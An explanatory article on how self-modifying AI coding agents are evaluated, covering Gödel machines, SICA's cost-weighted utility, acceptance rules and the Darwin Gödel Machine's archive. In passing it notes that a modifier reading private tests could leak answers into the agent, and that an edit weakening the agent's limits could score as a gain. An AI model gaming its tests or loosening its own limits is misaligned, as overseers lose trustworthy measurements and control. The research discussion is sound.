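# Measuring whether an AI agent's changes to itself are a net gain on benchmark tasks

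## What does it mean for a self-modification to be a net gain?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. A coding agent, for instance, reads a software project's files, runs commands, checks the error messages and picks the next edit. The model itself only turns text into more text. The agent's scaffold, which consists of the software and written instructions around the model, does the rest. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as model parameters plus a scaffold, and divides the scaffold into prompts (standing instructions that the model reads with every task), memory, tools the model can call, and control logic that determines, for example, when to retry and when to stop.

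A scaffold is text and code, and language models write both, so an agent can edit its own. The edit counts as a self-modification if it lasts. Ren and colleagues distinguish lasting changes from the temporary state of a task, such as a half-finished plan, which the agent normally discards when the task ends. For example, an agent that finds a project's tests in an unusual folder has only gained temporary knowledge, but if it rewrites its search tool so that every later task begins with a list of test folders, it has modified itself. Some systems also retrain the model's parameters, which takes far more computing and is usually harder to reverse. The coding agents that recent work focuses on leave the model fixed.

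A sensible-looking edit can make the agent perform worse. For example, a new paragraph in the prompt may prevent one kind of mistake but make the model miss something else. A self-modifying system therefore has to decide which edits to keep, usually by testing the edited agent on tasks.

### One round of self-modification

Suppose the logs of an agent's failed tasks show that it often rewrites a whole file to change one line and damages the rest of the file. A round of self-modification starts with a proposal to give the agent a tool that replaces single lines. The implementation is the code for the tool and its connection to the scaffold. The version of the agent without the tool is the incumbent, and the version with it is the candidate. The candidate attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and a rule determines from the results whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The scores and logs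 then go back to whatever writes the proposals, and the next round starts from the surviving version.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of checking the answers. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, each task has a software repository and an instruction, typically to fix a bug, and automatic tests check the agent's changes. Polyglot, another coding benchmark, covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks call for a solution in a single file. The AI company Anthropic calls one attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. It runs several trials because a model's output varies between runs.

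The round involves a modifier, which proposes and implements the change; an evaluator, which runs the tasks and scores the results; and an acceptance rule, which turns those results into a decision. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division, with a proposer, an evaluation harness and a gate. One agent may fill several of these roles. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, the same coding agent attempts the benchmark and edits its own code. Other designs use a separate agent, which is never modified, to write the new versions. A person can also fill a role. EURISKO, an early 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to judge the output and prune bad rules, as Ren and colleagues recount.

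It helps to separate the roles because their failures have different consequences. A modifier that proposes mostly bad changes wastes compute but does no lasting damage as long as the acceptance rule rejects them. A misleading evaluator is worse, because the system then adopts harmful changes and builds later ones on them. Caution alone doesn't solve this, since, as Wu and colleagues point out, a rule that rejects every proposal avoids bad changes but never improves the agent.

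### The true gain and the measured gain

To say that a change is an improvement, one must first say at what. Let P be a distribution of tasks, and let r(a, Z) be the score, between 0 and 1, that agent a gets on a task Z. The utility of the agent is its expected score on a task drawn from P:

U(a) = E[r(a, Z)], with Z drawn from P.

If each task is simply pass or fail, U(a) is the probability that the agent solves a randomly drawn task. The net gain of a self-modification is then

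U(candidate) − U(incumbent).

Wu and colleagues use this definition, and they count it as an error when the system accepts a change whose difference is zero or negative. False acceptances therefore include both useless and harmful changes. Because the two do different amounts of damage, they report them separately in their experiments.

Nobody observes U directly. In an invented example, the incumbent solves 20 of 50 tasks and the candidate, after the change, solves 23, so the measured success rate rises by 6 percentage points, from 40% to 46%. The candidate might have solved eight tasks that the incumbent failed and failed five that the incumbent solved, for a net gain of three. In a second run with the same agents and tasks, the incumbent might solve 22 and the candidate 21.

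Suppose that thousands of runs of both versions on these 50 tasks showed that the incumbent solves 21.5 on average and the candidate 22. The true net gain on this set would be 1 percentage point. The first test correctly showed a gain but exaggerated its size sixfold, and with slightly different luck it would have shown a loss. Statistical acceptance tests are meant to limit how often a system adopts a change because of such luck.

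Even thousands of runs would show only whether the change helped on these 50 tasks. *New Report*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be chosen for the benchmark. In NIST's comparison of language models on a science benchmark, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, an agent that gains 1 point on the 50 tasks could lose 1 point on the bug reports it receives next month.

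Both are legitimate targets, but a claim of net gain is ambiguous unless it specifies which one is meant. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) defines utility as average success over the tasks in its benchmark, which is the narrower choice. All SWE-bench tasks are in Python, so a new tool for running Python tests could clearly help there but get in the way on a Rust project.

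When a system changes how it trains its model, a claim of improvement should specify what improved. Wu and colleagues distinguish a frozen checkpoint, which is one particular trained model, from a training procedure, which produces a somewhat different model each time it runs. Evidence that one checkpoint beats the old one does not show that the new procedure will usually produce better checkpoints. A test of the procedure needs a new training run for each observation.

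### The Gödel machine: proof before change

The best-known theoretical answer to the problem of bad changes uses proof instead of tests. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

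The machine starts with two pieces of software. One is an ordinary problem solver that acts in the environment, and it may be quite poor. The other is a proof searcher, which works from a list of axioms. These describe how each instruction changes the state of the hardware, what actions cost and which inputs count as reward, what the machine may assume about its environment, and what its initial software is. A further axiom states the utility function. In the standard version this is the reward that the machine can expect from the present moment until the end of its life at time T:

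u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env],

where s is the machine's complete internal state and Env the state of its environment. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs. It looks for a theorem of one particular form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem: at a given time, u is higher if the machine switches to the rewrite than if it does not.

If the machine does not switch, it keeps running its current software, including the proof searcher, which may find a better rewrite later. The proof of the theorem must therefore show that switching now is better than continuing to search. A rewrite that improves on the current program but would hinder a much better one later fails this condition. The rewrite may also replace the proof searcher, so the proof has to cover its effect on all later self-modifications. Schmidhuber derives from this that, if the axioms are consistent,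 every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that executing it has higher utility than waiting for any alternative.

The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, not calculate either one. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to install, a short proof may be enough. But even with unlimited computing, the machine must pass over some rewrites that would help, because Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. With limited time and memory, it must also pass over rewrites whose proofs would take too long to find.

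For agents built on language models, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving a self-modification is a net gain is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. They give the example of extra tools. A coding agent with code search and a test runner should do better than one without them, but the effect depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a testing tool made for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Proving that the tool helps would require premises about how the model responds to it and about the projects the agent will work on. The model's parameters determine how it responds, but nobody has a short argument that starts from billions of parameters and concludes that the agent will fix more bugs. There is also no agreed formal description of the projects.

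The Gödel machine can handle randomness, since it reasons about expected values, and Wu and colleagues stress that its formalism accommodates uncertainty. The difficulty is getting an adequate model of a complex learning system, and then the proof. If the problem were reduced to a finite list of tasks, everything would in principle be computable, but the natural way to establish the result would be to run the agent on the list, which is a test. Schmidhuber's original design allows something similar. One of the machine's instructions turns an observed piece of its memory into a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

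### Judging a change by its results

The empirical approach is older than the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, studied learners that alter their own behaviour, and sometimes their own way of learning, during a single life that never restarts. Such a learner makes changes freely and saves what it needs to undo them. At intervals, the success-story algorithm tests the most recent group of changes still in force. It compares the average reward per unit of time since just before those changes with the average since just before the previous surviving group, or since the start of life if there is none. If the more recent average is not higher, the algorithm undoes the changes and repeats the test on the previous group.

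Suppose a learner has collected 20 units of reward when it makes change A at time 100, 50 units when it makes change B at time 200, and 70 units by time 300. It has earned 20 units in the 100 steps since B, a rate of 0.20, and 50 units in the 200 steps since A, a rate of 0.25. The algorithm undoes B because the rate since B is lower than the rate since A. It then keeps A because the rate since A is higher than the rate over the learner's whole life, which is 70 units in 300 steps, or about 0.23.

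Time spent on learning counts in the denominator, so a change that takes long to compute has to bring in enough extra reward to make up for that time. A change also gets credit for all the reward that comes after it, including reward from later changes that it made possible. In one case study, Schmidhuber and colleagues combined the algorithm with a program search that adapts to earlier solutions, and found large savings in search time over a series of increasingly complex environments. They acknowledge that the learner has only one life, so it gets only one observation of how useful any change has been and must assume that what has worked so far will go on working. The old version also doesn't run alongside the new one for comparison. In the example, B might have been a good change that happened to coincide with a harder stretch of the environment.

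Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, took up the same idea and contrasted it with the Gödel machine, although Schmidhuber, who devised that machine, was a co-author. They objected that searching for provably good rewrites requires either very powerful axioms, which demand great foresight from the programmer, or an impractical amount of computation. Their own system judges a change by its observed effects on performance. It consists of many small models, each linking a cause to an effect, and it changes by adding and removing them one at a time. A new model starts with a low reliability rating and has little influence until its predictions come true often enough. The system discards models that keep failing. After observing about 20 hours of interviews between people, the prototype took either role in such an interview, without errors by the researchers'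 account. This result is for the whole architecture, so it does not show how much this way of accepting changes contributed. Nivel and colleagues also acknowledge that the rewrites will be useless if the environment is too deceptive or supplies too little information.

Benchmarks fix one defect of these earlier schemes. An evaluator can reset the test environment and give the incumbent and the candidate the same tasks, so a hard stretch affects both. As Wang and colleagues state, this assumes that an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it attempts the task or on what happened before. But a benchmark score measures only the candidate's current performance, whereas the Gödel machine's proof and the success-story algorithm also accounted for the later changes that a change leads to. To connect the score to later improvement, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that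 codes better should also be better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. Wang and colleagues found this link to be weak, with some high-scoring agents producing poor descendants and some lower-scoring agents producing better ones.

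## How are success, cost and time combined into one utility score?

The simplest utility score is the share of tasks solved, but it leaves out cost and time. Model providers charge for every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model reads or writes, and a coding agent can use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task. If an agent changes itself to check every answer five times, it may solve a few more tasks at several times the price. To decide whether that change is a net gain, the system has to weigh solved tasks against money and time.

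Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, did this with a weighted sum. Their agent, SICA, edits its own codebase. For each benchmark problem, the evaluator records a score between 0 and 1, the cost in dollars and the time in seconds, and computes

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s)).

A correct solution that costs $2 and takes 150 seconds scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. At 300 seconds the system cancels the attempt and halves its utility. If the work done by then is correct and cost $2, it scores 0.35.

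Under the formula, one percentage point of accuracy adds 0.005 to average utility, and so does saving 20 cents or 6 seconds per problem. Because low cost and short running time count even when the agent fails, an agent that gave up at once on every problem would get 0.5, as much as one that solved everything at $10 a problem just inside the time limit. SICA's first version scored only slightly more, about 0.59 based on its published averages.

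SICA uses the utility score only to pick which archived version makes the next change, because Robeyns and colleagues don't train the model. The change starts from that version's own code. Every new version enters the archive with its results, good or bad, so a poor change stays on record but the system doesn't build on it.

### The SICA runs

The main run had 15 iterations, cost about $7,000 and used four benchmarks. Two already existed and had 50 questions each: SWE-bench Verified, a vetted subset of SWE-bench, and LiveCodeBench, whose questions resemble competitive programming. Robeyns and colleagues built the other two from real code repositories. In one, the agent had to reproduce an edit from a project's history, and in the other it had to find where the code defines a given symbol, such as a function name. Most of the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a sub-agent for reasoning used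 OpenAI's o3-mini.

Accuracy on the SWE-bench subset rose from 17% to 53% at iteration 14, and the run ended at 51%. The score fluctuated along the way, partly because of sampling noise, and fell from 47% at iteration 9 to 27% at iteration 13. From the first version to the last, LiveCodeBench rose from 65% to 71%, file editing from 82% to 91% and symbol location from 35% to 40%. Average cost fell from $1.91 to $1.70 per problem and average time from 130 to 115 seconds.

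Most of the changes concerned editing and finding code. The first version of the agent could only overwrite whole files, which is slow and uses many tokens. It soon wrote itself tools that change part of a file, and at iteration 9 it added a tool that finds symbols by parsing Python code. These are sensible improvements, but Robeyns and colleagues note that the five-minute limit probably lowered the starting scores and that much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper editing. So the rise from 17% partly measures how much more the agent could finish in five minutes. With an hour per task, the same changes might have gained much less.

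In a second run, the benchmarks were AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The agent gave itself a geometry specialist, a symbolic calculator and several checking procedures, but accuracy barely changed. The starting agent averaged 76% over the two benchmarks, while o3-mini alone, at its high reasoning setting, scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. Robeyns and colleagues found that in many runs the main agent passed the problem to the o3-mini sub-agent. They suspect that crude components meant to induce reasoning may interrupt a model that was trained to reason. A better scaffold could add little here, whereas on SWE-bench it could help the agent search and edit files.

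### A less accurate agent can win

The published averages show how the weights affect selection. Averaging the four benchmarks equally, iteration 12 has an accuracy of 0.593, at $1.58 and 103.9 seconds per problem. Iteration 14 has 0.620, at $2.20 and 117.1 seconds. The formula then gives

iteration 12: 0.296 + 0.211 + 0.163 = 0.670

iteration 14: 0.310 + 0.195 + 0.152 = 0.657.

Iteration 14 is 2.75 percentage points more accurate, but it costs 62 cents and 13.2 seconds more per problem. At SICA's exchange rates these are worth 3.1 and 2.2 points of accuracy, so the less accurate agent wins. Other weights change the result:

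| Weights on accuracy, cost and time | Iteration 12 | Iteration 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.670 | 0.657 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.655 | 0.650 |
| 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.639 | 0.642 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.593 | 0.620 |

If cost and time share the remaining weight equally, the order flips when accuracy has a weight of about 0.66. The caps matter too. With the original weights but caps of $20 and 600 seconds, each dollar or second counts half as much, and iteration 14 wins very narrowly.

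These calculations apply the formula to averages, whereas SICA scores each problem separately. The averages don't show how many problems hit the cost cap or incurred the timeout penalty, and those cases could reverse a gap of 0.013. If the ranking from the averages holds, iteration 12 is the best version until iteration 15, which reaches 0.678. Iteration 12 would then have written versions 13, 14 and 15, and the version with the headline 53% result would never have been chosen to write a new one.

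### What the sum hides

SICA's designers chose the rate of 20 cents per point of accuracy before the run, and the experiments don't show that a point is worth that much. Another user might reasonably choose a different rate. A company that pays engineers to fix the agent's failures would probably pay far more for accuracy, while someone who waits for each answer may care mostly about time.

Developers can postpone choosing weights by keeping every version that no other version beats on every measure. These versions form the Pareto frontier. *Meta-Harness* (2026) uses a frontier of accuracy against the amount of text put into the model's context, instead of fixing a single objective in advance. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) On SICA's averages, only iterations 10, 12 and 15 of the sixteen versions are on the frontier. Iteration 15 is more accurate, cheaper and faster than iteration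 14, so no positive weights would rank 14 first. But if each benchmark counts as a separate goal, iteration 14 joins the frontier because no other version matched its 53% on SWE-bench. Developers also still need a rule for selecting which version on the frontier makes the next change, and with many goals almost every version may be on it.

Averaging can also hide a regression. Between iterations 3 and 4 of the SICA run, mean accuracy rose by 2.5 points because the SWE-bench score rose by 16 points, even though the LiveCodeBench score fell by 10. Between iterations 11 and 12, accuracy fell by 6 points on LiveCodeBench and 5 on symbol location, and rose by only 2 on file editing. Utility still rose from 0.643 to 0.670 because the newer version was 67 cents cheaper and 26 seconds faster per problem.

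Scoring by task success alone removes the second kind of masking but not the first. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that keeps the version with the highest average success on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Success rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. But on the 30 hard tasks, the full evolved agent got 53.3%, while the starting agent with only the evolved long-term memory added got 63.3%. The paper attributes part of this gap to the 55 medium tasks, which dominate the average and pulled the system towards changes that suited them. On SWE-bench Verified, the full agent solved 75.6% of the tasks against 75.2% for the starting agent, but lost 6 points on the scikit-learn project and about 5 on each of two others. These losses amount to only one or two tasks per project, and the overall gain is just two tasks in 500, so both may be chance.

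Leaving cost out of the score doesn't always make the agent more expensive. The agent in *Agentic Harness Engineering* used 12% fewer tokens on SWE-bench Verified than its starting version. In *HarnessX* (2026), which also selects on task success, token use per task fell by about 25% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web searches and other tools, but rose by about 60% on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. Telling the modifier to limit cost doesn't guarantee that it will, so cost still has to be measured. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) reports that optimised agents cost more to run than the original on three of five benchmarks, although the instructions asked for any increase to be minimal.

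A utility score ignores any quality that none of its terms measures. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) gives the example of a new tool description that lowers token cost but weakens the limits on what the agent may do. This would count as an improvement under SICA's formula. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmark set, which would at least make the change visible. But if the safety test results went into the same average, a large enough gain in speed could still offset a loss of safety.

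### Minimum requirements instead of prices

Some qualities can instead be conditions that a change must meet. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) sets a minimum average correctness and, among the rules that meet it, looks for those that yield the shortest code at the lowest cost. Savings then cannot make up for correctness below the minimum. But correctness above the minimum gets no credit, so the choice of minimum largely determines the trade-off between correctness and savings, as the weights did before.

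*PRECEPT* (2026) aims to make a coding agent's output more secure and lets its ordinary performance fall no more than a small tolerance below that of the unmodified agent. If the rule instead allowed each version to score one point below the previous one, ten accepted changes could lower the score by ten points. Comparing each version with the original agent prevents this accumulation, but it would also let a later version lose almost all the gains of earlier ones.

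In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the tasks into two parts and show the modifier the logs from only one. They accept a change only if the number of solved tasks rises in at least one part and falls in neither. A change that gains eight tasks in one part and loses one in the other is therefore rejected, even though the total rises by seven. All nine of their combinations of model and benchmark ended with higher success in both parts. They call the part whose logs are hidden from the modifier held-out, but its results help decide which changes are kept, so its tasks are selection tasks too.

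A similar condition would have rejected twelve of SICA's fifteen modified versions. Only iterations 10, 11 and 15 did at least as well as the first version on all four benchmarks. Iteration 14 fails by one point on symbol location, which is surely too small a loss to justify rejecting a 36-point gain on SWE-bench. In a weighted sum, the gain would outweigh the loss.

### Protecting tasks already solved

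The strictest version of this idea works task by task. In *HarnessX*, a candidate must not fail any task that the system has already solved. Each task gets two attempts and counts as solved if either succeeds.

Allowing two attempts makes the check more lenient than it looks. If a change lowers an agent's chance of success on a task from 90% to 60% per attempt, the agent will still pass the task 84% of the time, since 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Small losses can build up over several accepted changes. On GAIA, with GPT-5.4 as the model, success peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and fell to 49.5% by the end of round 15, although the rule was in force throughout. *HarnessX* attributes the fall to such undetected losses. In another run, on telecoms customer-service dialogues, the system accepted several edits that each added a reminder to the agent's instructions. Later reminders conflicted with earlier ones,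 and the sixth lowered the agent's compliance with the company's rules from 94.7% to 80.7%.

A strict rule can also reject good changes. Suppose the current agent has solved 50 tasks and has a 98% chance of passing each one again. An exact copy would pass all 50 only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), so the rule would usually reject an agent that hadn't changed. Some tasks also need conflicting behaviour, so no single change can help one group without hurting another. *HarnessX* handles this by keeping several variants of the agent and sending each task to the variant with the best record on similar tasks. Its score on GAIA reached 87.4% and didn't decline afterwards, although the same tasks had guided the changes.

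Evidence suggests that the modifier is poor at predicting which tasks a change will break. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the modifier listed the tasks it predicted a change would fix and those it considered at risk. It anticipated 51% of the fixes but only 11% of the regressions. The system therefore has to test any tasks that a change must not break.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out how much loss on solved tasks is tolerable. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate. They split the net gain into two parts:

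U(candidate) − U(incumbent) = L + (1 − Z) × R.

L, the contribution from tasks the incumbent fails, is the average change in score on those tasks multiplied by Z. R is the average change in score on the tasks it solves, called retained tasks. Because results vary between runs, a task can belong partly to both groups. For example, a task the incumbent solves in 70% of runs counts 30% towards the failed tasks and 70% towards the retained ones.

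Suppose that scores on retained tasks change by at most δ on average, counting changes in either direction. In the worst case all of this change is loss, so a net gain is certain if L > (1 − Z)δ. If the incumbent fails 40% of tasks and δ is 0.05, L must exceed 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Average success on the failed tasks must then rise by more than 0.03 / 0.4 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues derive an acceptance rule, Two-Gate, that requires a large enough estimated L and a small enough estimated change on retained tasks. It accepts a candidate only if the guaranteed gain is still positive after an allowance for estimation error.

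The rule gets harder to satisfy as the agent improves. An agent that fails only 4% of pass-or-fail tasks can gain at most 0.04 from them, but with the same δ the required gain is more than 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048, so even a candidate that fixes every failure and breaks nothing cannot pass. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, Measured-margin, which replaces the worst case with an estimate of what the candidate actually lost on retained tasks. A candidate with no losses can then pass if the evaluation is precise enough to show that it had none.

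That proviso is hard to meet in practice. Cai and colleagues generated 288 outputs, each meant to be a modification of an agent for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. A rule that required both improvement and retention on 48 validation tasks accepted two of the outputs. On separate tasks, with three runs per agent and task, between 26% and 39% of the outputs from each of three generation methods appeared to meet both targets. Those estimates are noisy, but further runs confirmed that one rejected output improved performance on these tasks by at least 5.6 percentage points. Protecting solved tasks in this way therefore meant rejecting at least some real gains.

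Even this condition limits only the average change across retained tasks. If that average is at most 0.02, a group that makes up 5% of retained tasks could still change by as much as 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. If Rust projects were such a group, an agent could lose 40 points on them and still satisfy the condition. Cai and colleagues show that a stricter condition, which limits the average change among the worst-affected 5% of tasks, protects every group at least that large. In the worst case, estimating that quantity takes about 20 times as many observations as estimating the overall average.

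## How does the evaluator run its experiments and report back to the modifier?

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a good system for following the whole cycle because its designers published its prompts, formulas and logs. Zhang and colleagues started it from a deliberately simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. Every working version descended from this agent goes into an archive.

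### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A round begins with the choice of a parent, the archived agent that will write the next version. DGM picks it at random, with odds that rise with its score and fall with the number of its children. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n children that can still edit code, the weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent's chance of selection is this weight divided by the total weight of all agents in the archive. The first factor is 0.5 for an agent that solves half its tasks and drops quickly for weaker ones. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, while B solves 30%, C solves 20%, and both have no working children. Their weights are 0.100, 0.119 and 0.047, so B has a 45% chance of becoming the parent and A has 38%. Without children, A would have a weight of 0.5 and be by far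 the most likely parent.

DGM then usually draws one task that the parent failed and passes the log of that attempt to a separate model, OpenAI's o1. The prompt also contains the agent's source code, the bug report, the agent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. o1 must propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, and it can't be specific to that bug or project. Its answer includes a description of the new feature, written like a request on the software site GitHub.

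The parent receives this description as an ordinary programming task, with its own codebase as the project to edit. It doesn't see the failed attempt. In one of the rounds that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the new feature checked the agent's own fixes. If a fix was empty or changed only test files, the agent started again, making at most three attempts.

Since o1 reads the private tests, it could in principle slip their answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and modifications and found no sign of this.

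### Testing the child in stages

The evaluator first gives the child 10 SWE-bench tasks. These mainly check whether the child can still edit code, since an agent that rewrites its own editing tool can easily break it. A child that passes gets 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40% of all 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it gets another 140, for 200 in all.

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 60 tasks at about $350, or nearly $6 per task. Take an invented batch of 20 children, of which 10 can still edit code and one qualifies for the full test:

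| Stage | Children | New tasks per child | Task attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic check | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Wider test | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Full test | 1 | 140 | 140 |
| Total | | | 840 |

Testing all 20 children on 200 tasks would take 4,000 attempts. The staged test avoids 79% of these attempts and costs about $4,900 instead of $23,300. The assumption that half the children fail the basic check is realistic, since 51.3% of the agents DGM generated on SWE-bench could still edit code.

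Skipping the larger test leaves most of the archive with rougher scores. A good child that is unlucky on the first 60 tasks never gets the larger test, although it can still become a parent. Those 60 tasks also come from only two software projects, Django and Sphinx, so the evaluator would probably miss a change that helps mainly on other kinds of code.

### Keeping children that score worse

DGM adds any child that runs and can edit code to its archive, even if the child scores below its parent. A low score only makes an agent less likely to become a parent. SICA instead always builds on the version with the highest utility.

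Keeping weaker children can be useful because a change that lowers the score at first may help later. A new search tool might lower the score because the agent uses it at the wrong moments, then raise it once a later version has better instructions for the tool. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded two ancestors of the best agent in the SWE-bench run. These agents, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, but each later had a descendant that beat all its predecessors.

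The dips may not have been necessary, since another route might have led to an equally good agent. They may also have been noise, since each agent was tested only once. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026), a reanalysis of DGM's public logs, estimates that test noise alone could have a standard deviation of up to 3.3 percentage points. But such noise is also a reason not to discard a child after one disappointing score.

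### What the runs achieved

The SWE-bench run lasted 80 iterations, took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The best agent solved 50.0% of the 200 tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, solved 51.0% of the same tasks. A second run, on Polyglot, raised the score from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

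The improvements were the kind a human developer might make. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, lists better file viewing and editing, a check on fixes, a step that generates several solutions and picks the best, and a history of earlier attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of DGM with parts removed. In one, the starting agent wrote every new version, so the modifier never improved. Another had no archive and always modified its latest working version. A third kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The Polyglot figures are for the 50-task subset.

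| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed modifier | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress. It always built on the latest working agent, regardless of score, so it lacked selection by score as well as a store of old agents. The version that always built on the best-scoring agent achieved most of DGM's gain. Selection by score therefore seems to account for more of that gain than the freedom to return to weaker agents.

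The gaps between the top three rows are less certain. On Polyglot they are four or five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full DGM on that benchmark averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the difference there is more than luck, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for SWE-bench. The compared runs also had the same number of iterations but different costs. On SWE-bench, those with a fixed modifier or no archive cost about $10,000 each, less than half as much as the full DGM.

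### Did the failure logs guide the changes?

A rising score doesn't show that the diagnoses were good. If the modifier learns what to fix from a log, the resulting change should repair the task in that log more often than the parent's other failed tasks. DGM picks the task at random, so on average it should be as easy to repair as the others. Rong He could therefore use the public logs to compare the repair rates fairly.

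Of 145 changes with the necessary data, 12 repaired the task that had prompted them, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the prompting task and 11.6% for the parent's other failures, a difference well within the range of chance. The test would probably have detected a large benefit, since it had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points.

The logs may still have been useful. o1 is prompted to propose general improvements, which may help with every failure equally. Early in the SWE-bench run, it responded to three different failures from two projects by proposing the same tool, one that edits a range of lines instead of a whole file. The proposal was sensible, though o1 might have made it after reading only the agent's code.

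On SWE-bench, DGM sometimes replaces the failed task with a general goal that its designers wrote, such as avoiding attempts that leave the code unchanged. Across the three SWE-bench runs, changes based on such a goal raised the score by 0.34 points on average, while those based on a failed task raised it by 0.33.

Most changes had mixed effects. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical change repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, and the average gain was 1.1 points. To find out whether selection could turn such changes into a 30-point rise, He simulated the run with changes whose true effects varied but averaged zero. The simulated runs used DGM's rules for choosing parents. Their median highest score was 51%, close to the real run's 50%, and nine out of ten had a highest score between 37% and 65%. The simulation took its amount of variation from the real run, so it cannot rule out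 that well-aimed changes contributed, but DGM could have reached its result without them.

The reanalysis also suggests a different reason why the fixed modifier did worse, which is that fewer of its attempts produced a working agent. Higher-scoring agents did not make better changes to themselves, but they did produce working agents more reliably. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, the share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. With the fixed modifier, it fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because the code it had to edit became less and less like its own. Self-editing therefore gave the selection process more agents to choose from.

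### What should the report to the modifier contain?

In DGM, the agent that edits the code gets only a short description that another model wrote from one log. *Meta-Harness* instead stores the code, scores and complete logs of all earlier candidates in folders, which the modifier searches with ordinary command-line tools. In the most demanding setting, the modifier read a median of 82 files per round.

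An experiment on text classification tested how much access to the complete logs matters. A modifier that saw only code and scores reached a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding summaries written by a language model raised the median only to 34.9%, while adding the complete logs raised it to 50.0%. The best accuracy also rose, from 41.3% with only code and scores to 56.7% with the complete logs. Summaries may help so little because they are written before anyone knows what to look for, and so leave out the detail that connects a failure to a particular line of code.

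Detailed evidence about a failure can still lead to a bad change. In a controlled experiment by Rong He, the small language model Qwen3-4B rewrote its own instructions after seeing one question it had got wrong and the correct answer. The new instructions fixed that question 52% of the time and other failed questions 27% of the time, so the feedback did influence the change. But the score fell by 19 points on average, because the typical rewrite fixed about 10 of the 180 questions and broke about 44.

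More than half of the broken answers ran past the length limit or were in the wrong format, often because the model had rewritten the instruction line that covered both. In a second study, He kept that line outside the editable text, and the average loss on held-out questions was at most 1 point. The studies differed in other ways too, so the protected line may not explain the whole improvement. When the first study's instructions contained planted errors, the same kind of feedback raised the score by 5.4 points. A single failure seems most useful when the modifier can find a definite fault and remove it without rewriting everything else.

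A modifier also needs results from tasks the agent already solves. In *VERSE* (2026), the modifier can run small experiments on a draft before submitting it. One version, added to the Meta-Harness system, tested its drafts only on tasks that the current agent failed, so the experiments couldn't show whether a draft broke a task the agent already solved. This version performed worse than Meta-Harness without the extra tools. Another version, which also improved its own modifier, included a solved task in the experiments for 16 of 23 drafts.

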